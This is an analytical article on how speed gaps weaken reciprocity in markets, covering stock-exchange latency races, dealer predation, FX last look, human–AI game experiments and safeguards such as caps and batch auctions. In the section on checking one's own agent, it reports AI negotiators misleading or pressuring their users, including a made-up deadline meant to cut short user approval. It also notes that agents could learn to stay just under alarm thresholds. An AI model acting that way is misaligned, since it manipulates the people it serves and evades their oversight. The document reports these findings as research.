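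The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, so about 2,700 could run in a row in the time a person takes to press a button. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

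Six firms won 82% of the races. Traders outside this group made 58% of the offers that race winners took. The table shows both groups' gains and losses on their accepted offers, measured ten seconds after the trade.

| | Six most successful firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per £1 million traded outside races | £35 gain | £15 gain |
| Average result per £1 million traded in races | £170 loss | £193 loss |
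| Share of races in which they tried to cancel their offer in time | 35% | 8% |

The slow firms rarely tried to withdraw an old price. But the six fast firms lost nearly as much as the others when someone took their offers in a race, so speed gave them only limited protection. When an exchange handles messages one at a time, every race has a winner and a loser, even if two firms are equally fast and learn the news together. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange.

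The average race was worth only about £2, but there were around 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies in the study, worth about £132,000 in total. The fast firms have a high exploitation multiplier because they repeat these small gains so quickly.

The firms making the offers recover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread, which is the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Race profits came to 0.53 hundredths of a percent of all trading outside races, and the average trader paid a little over 3 hundredths of a percent in spread. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. They extrapolated this estimate from nine weeks of data from one exchange,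 and the data are now more than ten years old.

A wider spread doesn't drive out slow firms. In the model that Aquilina and colleagues use, a fast firm that makes an offer gives up the chance to snipe it, so it also wants a spread wide enough to compensate. Slow firms lose every race but still break even at this spread, which ordinary investors pay to both kinds of firm.

These traders meet often enough for reciprocity, since the same few firms win most of the races every day. But a slow firm can't exclude the firms that sniped it yesterday from its offers. It can widen its spread, but this doesn't deter sniping because snipers pay the same price as traders who have never sniped. Responding sooner wouldn't help the slow firm single out the snipers. Batch auctions, which collect orders for a moment and process them together, would address the race itself.

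### Dealers who spare each other

In markets with a few large dealers who know each other, a trader can expect rivals to remember what it did. On 2 August 2004, Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes, mostly through electronic trades, and bought some back more cheaply less than an hour later. The sale was legal, but other dealers told the New York Times that it broke an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. If they were right, this counts as a failure of reciprocity, because the dealers had an agreement and could see who had broken it.

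*Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan) explains how such an agreement can last and why it sometimes fails. Occasionally, a dealer has to sell a large holding by a deadline, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. The other dealers can let it sell gradually, or they can exploit it by selling first, which pushes the price down, and buying back later. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) also describes this strategy.

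In Carlin and colleagues' model, a predator gains only half to four-fifths of what the victim loses, so two dealers who each get into trouble from time to time can both do better by sparing each other. Suppose a predator gains 1 and a victim loses 2, the ratio most favourable to cooperation. Each dealer has a 10% chance of having to sell in any period, and each loses 2 if both have to sell at once and race each other.

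By keeping the agreement, a dealer avoids a loss of 2 in 10% of periods, worth 0.2 on average. It gives up a gain of 1 in the 9% of periods when only the other dealer is in trouble, which costs 0.09. The agreement is therefore worth 0.11 per period. With a trigger strategy, a dealer resists exploiting the other today if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.90.

If each dealer has to sell in half of all periods, the threshold falls to 0.57, because each expects to need the other's restraint soon.

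The agreement also depends on both dealers needing it about equally. Suppose one has to sell in 10% of periods and the other in 4%. By cooperating, the safer dealer avoids an average loss of 0.08 but gives up an average gain of 0.096, so it is better off exploiting its partner at every opportunity, however patient it is. When forced sales are rare, the agreement can hold only if the safer dealer needs help at least half as often as the other, or at least four-fifths as often in the least favourable markets.

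Both dealers in the model trade equally fast, but a speed gap could create this kind of imbalance. If a fast trader can sell its holdings before anyone notices that it has to, it rarely needs others to refrain from exploiting it, so it has little reason to refrain from exploiting them. The slow trader's ability to retaliate then matters less, because the fast trader would lose little if the agreement ended. This argument extends the model and is not one of Carlin and colleagues' results.

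### When a forced sale is too big to spare

The discussion so far has assumed that every forced sale is the same size, but in practice sizes vary. In the model, the gain from exploiting a sale grows with the square of its size, so a sale three times as large is nine times as profitable to exploit, while the future value of the agreement stays the same. Carlin and colleagues show that the dealers can agree to spare each other when a sale is below a certain size, exploit each other when it is above that size, and return to cooperation afterwards without punishing anyone.

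Putting the 10% example into their formulas, with sizes that follow a normal distribution, gives these limits:

| Discount factor per period | Largest sale that dealers spare | Share of forced sales above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.977 | None | All |
| 0.977 | 1.37 standard deviations | About 17% |
| 0.99 | About 3.3 standard deviations | About 0.1% |

Very patient dealers cooperate nearly all the time, so the market seems able to absorb large sales easily, but it loses that ability when a dealer needs it most. Carlin and colleagues suggest this explains why markets seize up rarely but severely.

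Dealers can cooperate more easily when they trade with each other in several markets, because if one cheats in one market, the other can stop holding back in all of them. Some dealers who couldn't sustain an agreement in one market can do so in two. But when a very large forced sale ends their cooperation, it ends in every market at once.

Everyone in this model has the chance to respond, unlike in the flash crash. The dealers see each other's forced sales immediately and know who exploited whom. Cooperation breaks down because the gain from a single large breach exceeds the value of the relationship.

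Carlin and colleagues cite evidence that relationships matter, though they didn't test the model on data. The cost of trading a stock rose around the time the New York Stock Exchange moved it to another part of its trading floor. Brokers who moved with the stock, and so kept dealing with the same specialist, paid less than others. That difference may partly reflect which brokers chose to move.

### Last look in currency trading

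Most large currency trades take place directly between a dealer and a client, or on electronic platforms where dealers post prices. A dealer whose price is a few milliseconds old faces the same danger as a slow firm on the stock exchange. Currency dealers have an unusual defence called last look. After a client accepts a quoted price, the dealer has a short time, typically milliseconds, to reject the trade.

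Suppose a dealer offers to sell €1 million at $1.1000 per euro, and a faster client sees that the market has risen to $1.1003. With a firm quote, the dealer would lose $300. With last look, the dealer can check the market again and refuse the trade.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *The Role of Last Look in Foreign Exchange Markets* (2015) describes the advantages and dangers of last look from the viewpoint of a large client, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Dealers who can reject a trade at an old price can offer larger amounts at narrower spreads. In US stock markets, where quotes are generally binding, trading firms protect themselves by making small offers and cancelling about 20 out of every 21 before anyone accepts them.

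Last look can also harm the client, because it lets the dealer see how the price moves before deciding whether to trade, without paying for that right. If the market falls to $1.0997 after the client accepts, a dealer that checks only for its own losses accepts the trade and gains $300. A dealer that applies the same limit in both directions would reject this trade too. The dealer also learns what the client wants to buy, even if it refuses to sell. It can try to buy the euros first and accept the order only if it finds them at a low enough price, or use this information when the client asks for another price.

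Last look gives the slower dealer back its chance to respond without relying on reciprocity. The dealer responds to a bad trade by cancelling it, so it doesn't need to wait for another trade with the client or value future dealings. It also doesn't need to know who the client is, which helps on the many electronic platforms that hide clients' names. When it deals with clients directly, it can also treat some differently from others. According to *From BAML to UBS*, banks have defended longer waits before accepting orders as protection against clients who trade only when they can see that the bank's price is out of date.

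These extra waits, known as hold times, have become hard to defend. Once a dealer has checked the price and the client's credit, waiting longer mostly lets it see where the market goes next. The Full FX's *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look* reports that critics call this a "free option". *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look* reports that the Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which oversees the industry's code of conduct, has since said dealers should add no hold time to their last-look checks. FX Markets' *Direction of travel on last look becomes clear* names Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS among the dealers that dropped theirs. NatWest Markets kept a hold time of 25 milliseconds for the time being, about a ninth of the time a person needs to press a button.

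Clients can reciprocate when they track how dealers use last look. Norges Bank Investment Management records how often each dealer offers the best price, how often it rejects orders, and how the market and the dealer's own quotes move after a rejection. It uses this record to choose which dealers to approach for each order. Although a dealer decides in milliseconds and the client reviews those decisions much later, the client can still respond effectively because it knows which dealer made each one and can take its business elsewhere.

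The firm had some reason for suspicion. Rejection rates differed widely between dealers but generally didn't depend on the size of the trade or how much prices were moving, although they should have if dealers were only managing risk. There was also some sign that prices tended to move against the firm after a rejection. But the firm judged that, on average, the cost of rejections wasn't out of proportion to the benefits of last look, and it credited strong competition among dealers for this.

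This is one large client's account of its own dealings, without published figures, but it is the clearest case here of reciprocity working across a large speed gap. A smaller client would find it harder to copy because it has fewer trades to judge a dealer by and less business to withdraw.

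## Experiments in which people play and bargain with AI agents

Norges Bank Investment Management could hold much faster currency dealers to account because it recorded what they did and used those records to choose its dealers. Experiments with AI partners test whether ordinary people do anything similar. Most run in rounds, and the machine can't act again until the person has chosen, so each side can respond after one round however fast the machine is. These experiments test whether people trust a machine and respond when it breaks that trust, but not what happens when it can act thousands of times before they do.

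### Chatting with a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British university laboratories each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. With these payoffs, a trigger strategy can support cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35%.

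OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played against 180 of the participants, who knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The other 54 played with one another. The AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The first row of the table gives the percentage of rounds in which people cooperated, and the other rows give the estimated percentage of people who followed each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Human, chat before every round |
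|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 49 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Trigger strategy | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Other | 5 | 20 | 42 | 12 |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and talking again before every round added less than one more point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that cooperation rarely needed repairing through further talk, because the AI nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and in those games the person almost always defected first. Location could explain part of the effect of chat, because the two AI treatments with chat took place in Lancaster and the other two treatments in Birmingham. However, both laboratories recruit similar undergraduates.

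Most people with a human partner reciprocated, using either tit-for-tat or a trigger strategy. When people played with the AI and had the same opportunities to chat, tit-for-tat disappeared and unconditional cooperation became the most common strategy. But only 40% of people cooperated unconditionally, and the two strategies grouped under "other" also respond to defection.

Anwar and Georgalos warn against reading too much into these estimates. As long as nobody defects, a person who always cooperates makes the same choices as one who plays tit-for-tat or a trigger strategy. Their choices can differ only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 16% of rounds in the two AI treatments with chat. Some people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to punish.

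### Whether people punish a machine

Anwar and Georgalos report that players, counting both people and the AI, almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish. The AI wrote nearly all the messages that set out such rules. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the games with chat before every round. Only 1.6% of people's 849 contributions to those chats, or about 14, contained a threat, so the AI must have made at least 94 of the 108 threats.

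People's responses to defection are better evidence. People punished 32% to 72% of defections, depending on the treatment, and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. Without chat, the AI punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

But people rarely faced an unprovoked defection. Going by the paper's percentages, the AI defected first in only about 22 of its 1,260 games. Many of its other defections were probably retaliation, and people who accept retaliation for their own defection aren't necessarily easy to exploit. How people would treat an AI that set out to exploit them is still largely unknown.

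### Why weak punishment matters more with a fast partner

Suppose the slow side reviews the relationship at intervals of τ and, if it finds a breach, ends cooperation for good with probability p. The same comparison as in the reaction-lag condition shows that the fast side cooperates if

rτ < ln(1 + pπ/(kg)),

where k is the exploitation multiplier. This is a derivation and not a published result. The table applies it to the running example, with a weekly review and a fast side that discounts at 10% a year.

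| Exploitation multiplier k | Share of breaches the slow side must punish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 780 | About 100% |

At k = 1, the slow side can overlook hundreds of breaches for each one it punishes and still deter cheating, because the fast side would lose far more if the relationship ended than it gains from a week of cheating. Punishing half of the breaches is no longer enough at k = 500.

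Forgiving quickly weakens deterrence even more. If the slow side punishes half of all breaches by withdrawing for only a week, then at k = 1 the fast side gains an extra 4 from a week of cheating and loses 6 when punished, or 3 on average, so it comes out ahead. At k = 100, the slow side would have to withdraw for about three years to deter cheating.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

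Many learning programs were once too slow to play with people. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) explain that these programs needed thousands of rounds to play well even in the simplest games, while people will tolerate about 100 at most. The team tested S++, a program that learns in fewer rounds, in games with 58 people. It did about as well with human partners as other humans did.

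S++ still couldn't reliably establish cooperation with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, improved it by adding cheap talk, which means messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs. Their new program, S#, sent messages from a fixed list and used its partner's proposals to help pick a strategy. The researchers ran three studies with 220 people in total. In the last one, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#.

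The S# program usually did what it had announced, while a sizeable share of people broke some of their promises. Many people also defected after cooperation was established, which nearly always lowered their own earnings. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S# programs if people had kept their promises and kept cooperating once they had started.

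Those experiments hid the machine's identity. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) instead told 698 people, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a human or a bot. Each person then played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a human or with the program S++. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with other humans. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the program's advantage.

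The researchers also told another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this advice made no difference. The prejudice also affected how the program played. S++ lowers its target payoff when its results fall short, and a lower target makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot.

Psychologists call this reluctance to cooperate with machines the machine penalty. *When Trust Collides* (2025) also found that people cooperated more with a partner labelled human than with one labelled a language model or a rule-based program. They took longest to decide when they thought their partner was human.

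Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could chat. Cooperation was 8 percentage points higher with the AI than with a human, though this difference wasn't quite statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether there would have been a penalty without it.

### A machine that never forgives

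In most of these games, people had to guess how their partner would respond to a defection. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), however, participants played 24 repeated games against a computer that they knew would follow a trigger strategy. They earned 75 for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated, and 30 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, a person earns most by always cooperating if the chance of another round is above 0.5, and by always defecting if it is below.

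Participants understood much of this. As the chance of another round rose from 0.1 to 0.7, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% to 76%, a much stronger response than in comparable games between people. A prompt and certain response from a machine deters many people from defecting, which supports the slow side's half of the two-lag condition.

But the threat didn't work reliably. Just over half the participants cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer would never cooperate again. Others began by cooperating and defected later, perhaps because they guessed the game was about to end. A machine that permanently stops cooperating after one defection would lose many profitable partners who had only made a mistake.

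### An auction in real time

Few experiments let people and machines act whenever they like. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports one with 1,395 people. Each pair played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Either player could raise the highest bid by 5 at any moment. Both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

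Two players can both profit by taking turns to win at a low price. Both finished ahead in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an AI agent. The agents had learned from the play of 206 human pairs, only 28 of which had managed this, so the result may reflect their training more than a general difficulty in cooperating with machines.

People also bid differently depending on what they were told about their opponent. The typical final price rose by 6.7 points when they were told that the opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 points when they were told that it might be an AI trained to play optimally, whoever the opponent really was.

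Ferraz and Houf slowed the agents to a human pace. The agents took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for human opponents. Within the range of bidding speeds in the experiment, a faster bid by the opponent didn't change whether people stayed in the auction.

The agents in this auction never gave up when they were only one bid behind, so a person could win a round only by raising a second time before the agent replied. Under the auction's rules, an agent that behaved the same way but replied instantly would never lose a round, though Ferraz and Houf didn't test this.

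### Bargaining with a partner labelled AI

People also offer worse terms to a partner they think is a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) report on 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points, and two players could leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made all the decisions.

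In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. When players labelled human could make an offer to one opponent of each kind, they offered the other human 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. The supposed AIs were part of a deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. This difference accounted for 29% of the gap in earnings, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

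The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. An operator might therefore lose some of the gains from a fast agent because people offer the agent less. The experiment can't show how large that loss would be with real AI agents, which may bargain differently from people.

Total earnings can also be a poor guide to how a negotiation went. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) used the same bargaining game to compare people, language models and programs that calculate the value of each offer statistically. The language models accepted most offers, people made concessions for fairness, and the statistical programs bargained aggressively and often refused offers. The overall gains from trade could still be similar. The study did not test the effect of speed.

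### How fast the machines were

In several of these experiments, the AI was the slower party. Anwar and Georgalos gave people 120 seconds to chat with the AI before every round but 40 seconds with another person, because the AI's replies took time to arrive. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a negotiation could ask an AI for advice, for feedback on their plans, or to act for them. The AI took 10.55 seconds on average, or 18.3% of the time allowed for a decision.

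The clearest test of reply speed with people used conversation rather than bargaining. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) had 54 people talk with virtual agents that replied after different delays. Most said they would use the fastest, and 25 named quick replies as the main reason for choosing their favourite. People may therefore prefer the fastest agents, even though those agents could take the most advantage of them.

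| Study | Pace of the AI or program | Did the researchers vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Georgalos | One move per round, slow replies in chat | No |
| Crandall and colleagues | One move per round | No |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) | One move per round | No |
| Duffy and colleagues | One move per round | No |
| Ferraz and Houf | Real time, slowed to a human pace | No |
| Godazgar and colleagues | People made every decision | No |
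| *Choose Your Agent* | Replies took about 10 seconds | No |
| *Mitigating Response Delays* | Replies after different delays | Yes, but in conversation only |

Nishimoto and colleagues varied the delay in a prisoner's dilemma, but only between AI agents. A direct test with people would compare an agent that makes several moves for each of theirs with the same agent limited to one move for each of theirs. It would also need an agent that would exploit its partner, which GPT-5.2 mostly didn't do in Anwar and Georgalos's games.

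### When the first reply wins

Speed can also decide who gets to make a deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. AI agents acting for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, question the agents of suitable businesses, and pay for one of the proposals they receive. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

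The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the setting where GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, it still picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

The order of the search results had much less effect. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, the strongest models chose each about equally often. They could compare offers that arrived together, but tended to accept the first adequate one when offers arrived one after another.

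If only the order of arrival matters, a seller that replies a millisecond before its rivals gains as much as one that replies an hour before them. A shopkeeper who answers by hand would almost always come last, however good the offer. This resembles the races on the London Stock Exchange, although buyers in the simulated market did not have to accept the first offer.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents given a longer list contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept those businesses' early proposals.

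The researchers measured how often agents chose each proposal by its order of arrival, but didn't vary the time between proposals. Their figures don't show how much better a late offer would have to be to win. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, still checks for this kind of bias first, because if an agent simply takes the first offer, its choices don't reveal its preferences.

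No people took part in the simulated market, and neither side learned from earlier deals. The slower sellers had no way to retaliate against the faster ones, who hadn't broken any bargain. In a real market, a customer who kept getting poor meals might eventually switch to another agent, but the restaurants that had replied too late would already have lost those orders.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), AI agents haggled over a camera. They generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and on a lower price when the buyer made the first offer. The advantage of opening comes from the order of offers, not the time between them, so a faster agent gains it only if the negotiation lets whoever is ready first make the opening offer.

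## Ways to let the slow side answer in time

Deterrence fails when the fast side can take too much before the slow side responds. To prevent this, the slow side can respond sooner, leave less to take, or slow the fast side down.

### Responding automatically

The slow side can choose its response in advance and have a program carry it out. A shop might have its payment system stop paying refunds to any agent that draws a certain number of complaints. In the running example, where the fast side discounts at 10% a year, a response within one minute deters cheating at an exploitation multiplier k of up to about 7.9 million, compared with about 780 for a weekly review. A program also responds every time, whereas the people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment often let defections go unpunished.

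False alarms can undo this advantage. If the program permanently ends the relationship after any alarm, and a false one occurs every 100 days on average, the relationship is worth 1.6 to the fast side instead of 60. The agent then has little reason to cooperate, because it expects to lose the customer soon even if it does.

A better program suspends the agent until a person has reviewed the case. If each review takes a day, the same false alarms take up only about 1% of the parties' time working together. The program still stops a theft within a minute, and the person decides whether to end the relationship. But an agent that learns what triggers the alarm can stay just below the threshold, and reacting to every report loses the benefit of reviewing noisy records in batches.

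### Giving the slow side its own agent

A fixed rule can't deal with a breach that nobody foresaw, but an AI agent might. Using equally fast agents on both sides removes the speed gap between the agents, but whether this supports reciprocity depends partly on what people tell their agents to do.

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) studied how people behave when they program a machine to act for them. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes their first experiment, in which 96 Americans played ten rounds of a four-person prisoner's dilemma. In each round, their car stopped and they chose between turning on the air conditioning and saving energy. The half who programmed the car in advance saved energy more often than the half who chose on the spot.

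*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports experiments with 1,225 people in which programming a machine in advance led to more selfless choices, even when people could change their minds at any time. The researchers had expected delegation to make people more selfish. They concluded that planning ahead makes short-term rewards less prominent.

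The generosity also appeared whether the other players cooperated or competed. This helps a group trying to save energy, but it doesn't deter a competitive opponent from cheating. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which groups had to reach a shared target. People who delegated seemed less affected by a bad first round than people who played for themselves. Someone who wants an agent to defend them may have to tell it explicitly when to stop cooperating.

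### Checking one's own agent

An owner who delegates to an agent becomes the slow side in a new relationship with that agent. This is usually an easier position, because the owner chooses the agent and can read its messages. But owners don't always notice when the agent serves them badly.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. In two parallel runs, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

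*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that buyers with weaker agents pay about 2% more. A slow side that buys a cheap, weaker agent may therefore keep up in speed but negotiate worse terms.

Staying involved helps the slow side, but it also creates risks. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents. In some, a simulated user advised one of the agents and had to consent to the final deal. That side earned 13.7% more on average, while users who sent only neutral messages gained nothing from being present. But in 14.3% of games with an advising user, the agent misled or pressured that user. One agent announced that it would close the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. An invented deadline like this takes away the time that the approval step should give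 the user to respond.

Approval can also cost the owner money. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people traded in groups of three with help from an AI that served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted alone. They preferred the adviser to the delegate, by 44% to 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. People with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored good proposals. *Choose Your Agent* suggests veto windows as a compromise, in which the agent acts alone but the owner has some time to stop it.

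### Programs that read each other

If each side's agent can read the other's program before acting, neither has to wait for a breach. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program to a shared computer, and the programs can compare each other's text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

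With the running example's payoffs, two copies of this program earn 6 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet once and care nothing about the future. The reaction lag disappears because the program responds to the other side's rule before either side has acted.

Letting players read each other's programs makes a bargain possible but doesn't settle its terms. Tennenholtz proves that they can then reach any outcome in which each chooses its own odds independently and gets at least its minimax value. Some of these outcomes are very uneven, including the 8.4 to 0 split that an instantly reacting fast side could impose. A general theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

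The matching rule is also fragile, because two programs with the same intentions will defect if their text differs by a single character. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a sturdier program. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. A constant defector earns 10 when the program cooperates outright and 0 otherwise, or 10ε on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

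1 − ε ≥ 0.4.

This is the running example's threshold for the discount factor, with the chance of running a simulation in place of patience. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between such programs and repeated games. When ε is 0.01, two of these programs need about 100 runs on average to reach a decision. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so their number can grow without limit.

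Other programs look for a mathematical proof that their opponent will cooperate, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different programs of this kind also cooperate with each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead has language models judge what the other side's code will do. This is more practical than finding a proof, but the models can be wrong.

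All these methods need a guarantee that the program each side reads is the one that will run. The fast side can still take 10 if it can swap its program after the slow side's program has decided to cooperate. A neutral platform could run both programs, but the two sides would have to trust it and let each other read their rules.

### Limiting what the fast side can take

An exposure cap limits what the fast side can gain before the next review, so it works however fast the agent is. Suppose the fast side can make a single grab worth G on top of its normal earnings, and the slow side ends the relationship after a lag of τ. Until then, the fast side still earns the cooperative flow π. Grabbing doesn't pay if

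G + π(1 − e^(−rτ))/r ≤ π/r, which rearranges to G ≤ e^(−rτ)π/r.

This limit is a derivation and not a published result. In the running example, with payoffs accruing by the year, it gives these caps:

| Fast side's discount rate, per year | Immediate response | Weekly review | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A party that discounts at 10% a year in a relationship expected to last two years would have a rate of 0.6. If the relationship had only about a month left, the rate would be about 12. For longer relationships, the cap depends almost entirely on the relationship's value, and reviewing more often hardly changes it.

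At k = 1,000 and a discount rate of 0.1, an agent could take about 77 in a week, more than its future dealings with the slow side are worth. Capping that amount at 50 would restore deterrence without a faster review. If the slow side punishes only half of all breaches, it has to halve the cap.

A cap that deters a calculating agent may still be far too high for the slow side. The slow side could lose 59.9 to a bug, or about ten years of its earnings from cooperation, so it should also consider how large a loss it can withstand. The cap also has to cover everything one operator controls, because an operator that can open 100 accounts with a cap of 5 each can take 500.

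Staged exchange applies the same limit to a large deal by dividing it into parts. Even a simple swap can be a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other wants, and each does best by getting the other's cap and keeping their own. They can't usefully swap half a cap, but a business can pay for a large order in instalments and check each delivery before paying for the next.

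With weekly checks, an advance of 100 must be split into at least two instalments at a discount rate of 0.1 and at least eleven at 0.6, which stretches the second deal over eleven weeks. If the parties expect no further business, the fast side can gain by cheating on the last instalment, however small, because the threat of ending the relationship no longer deters it. A deposit that the fast side forfeits if it cheats can replace that threat, but someone has to hold the deposit and decide who is at fault.

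Caps are hard to set because they also block honest deals. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes tiers of economic powers for AI agents, with audits to determine each agent's tier. If the pass marks are too low, the system is unsafe, and if they are too high, it restricts useful trade. Full audits take a lot of computing power, so the paper suggests less demanding screening tests that trigger a full audit only when necessary.

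### Speed bumps on exchanges

The US exchange operator IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay alone wouldn't change who wins a race to trade on an old price, because a seller's request to cancel would be delayed just as long as the order the seller was trying to avoid. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* reproduces a ruling that describes how IEX's software also detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step and then updates traders' prices on IEX more quickly. The software often finishes before the fast trader's order is through the delay.

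The delay is more than four times as long as the average race on the London Stock Exchange, but only about a six-hundredth of the time a person takes to press a button. People can't act that quickly themselves, so the delay protects them only if the exchange's software responds on their behalf.

The Securities and Exchange Commission approved a version for options trading in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, challenged the approval in court. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026). The software may change a price on IEX after a trader sees it but before the trader's order arrives.

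According to Global Trading's *IEX*, the Commission answered that investors don't typically trade in microseconds and that the software would only rarely cancel or change a price. The appeals court rejected Citadel's challenge on 29 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the court found substantial evidence that trading on old prices harms the options market. The venue hadn't opened yet, so the case couldn't show whether the delay would make options cheaper to trade.

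### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges stop processing orders one at a time and instead hold auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange treats all orders in an interval as simultaneous and trades them at one price. If the orders at that price can't all be filled, traders share the available quantity, so an order has no advantage from arriving a microsecond before another in the same interval.

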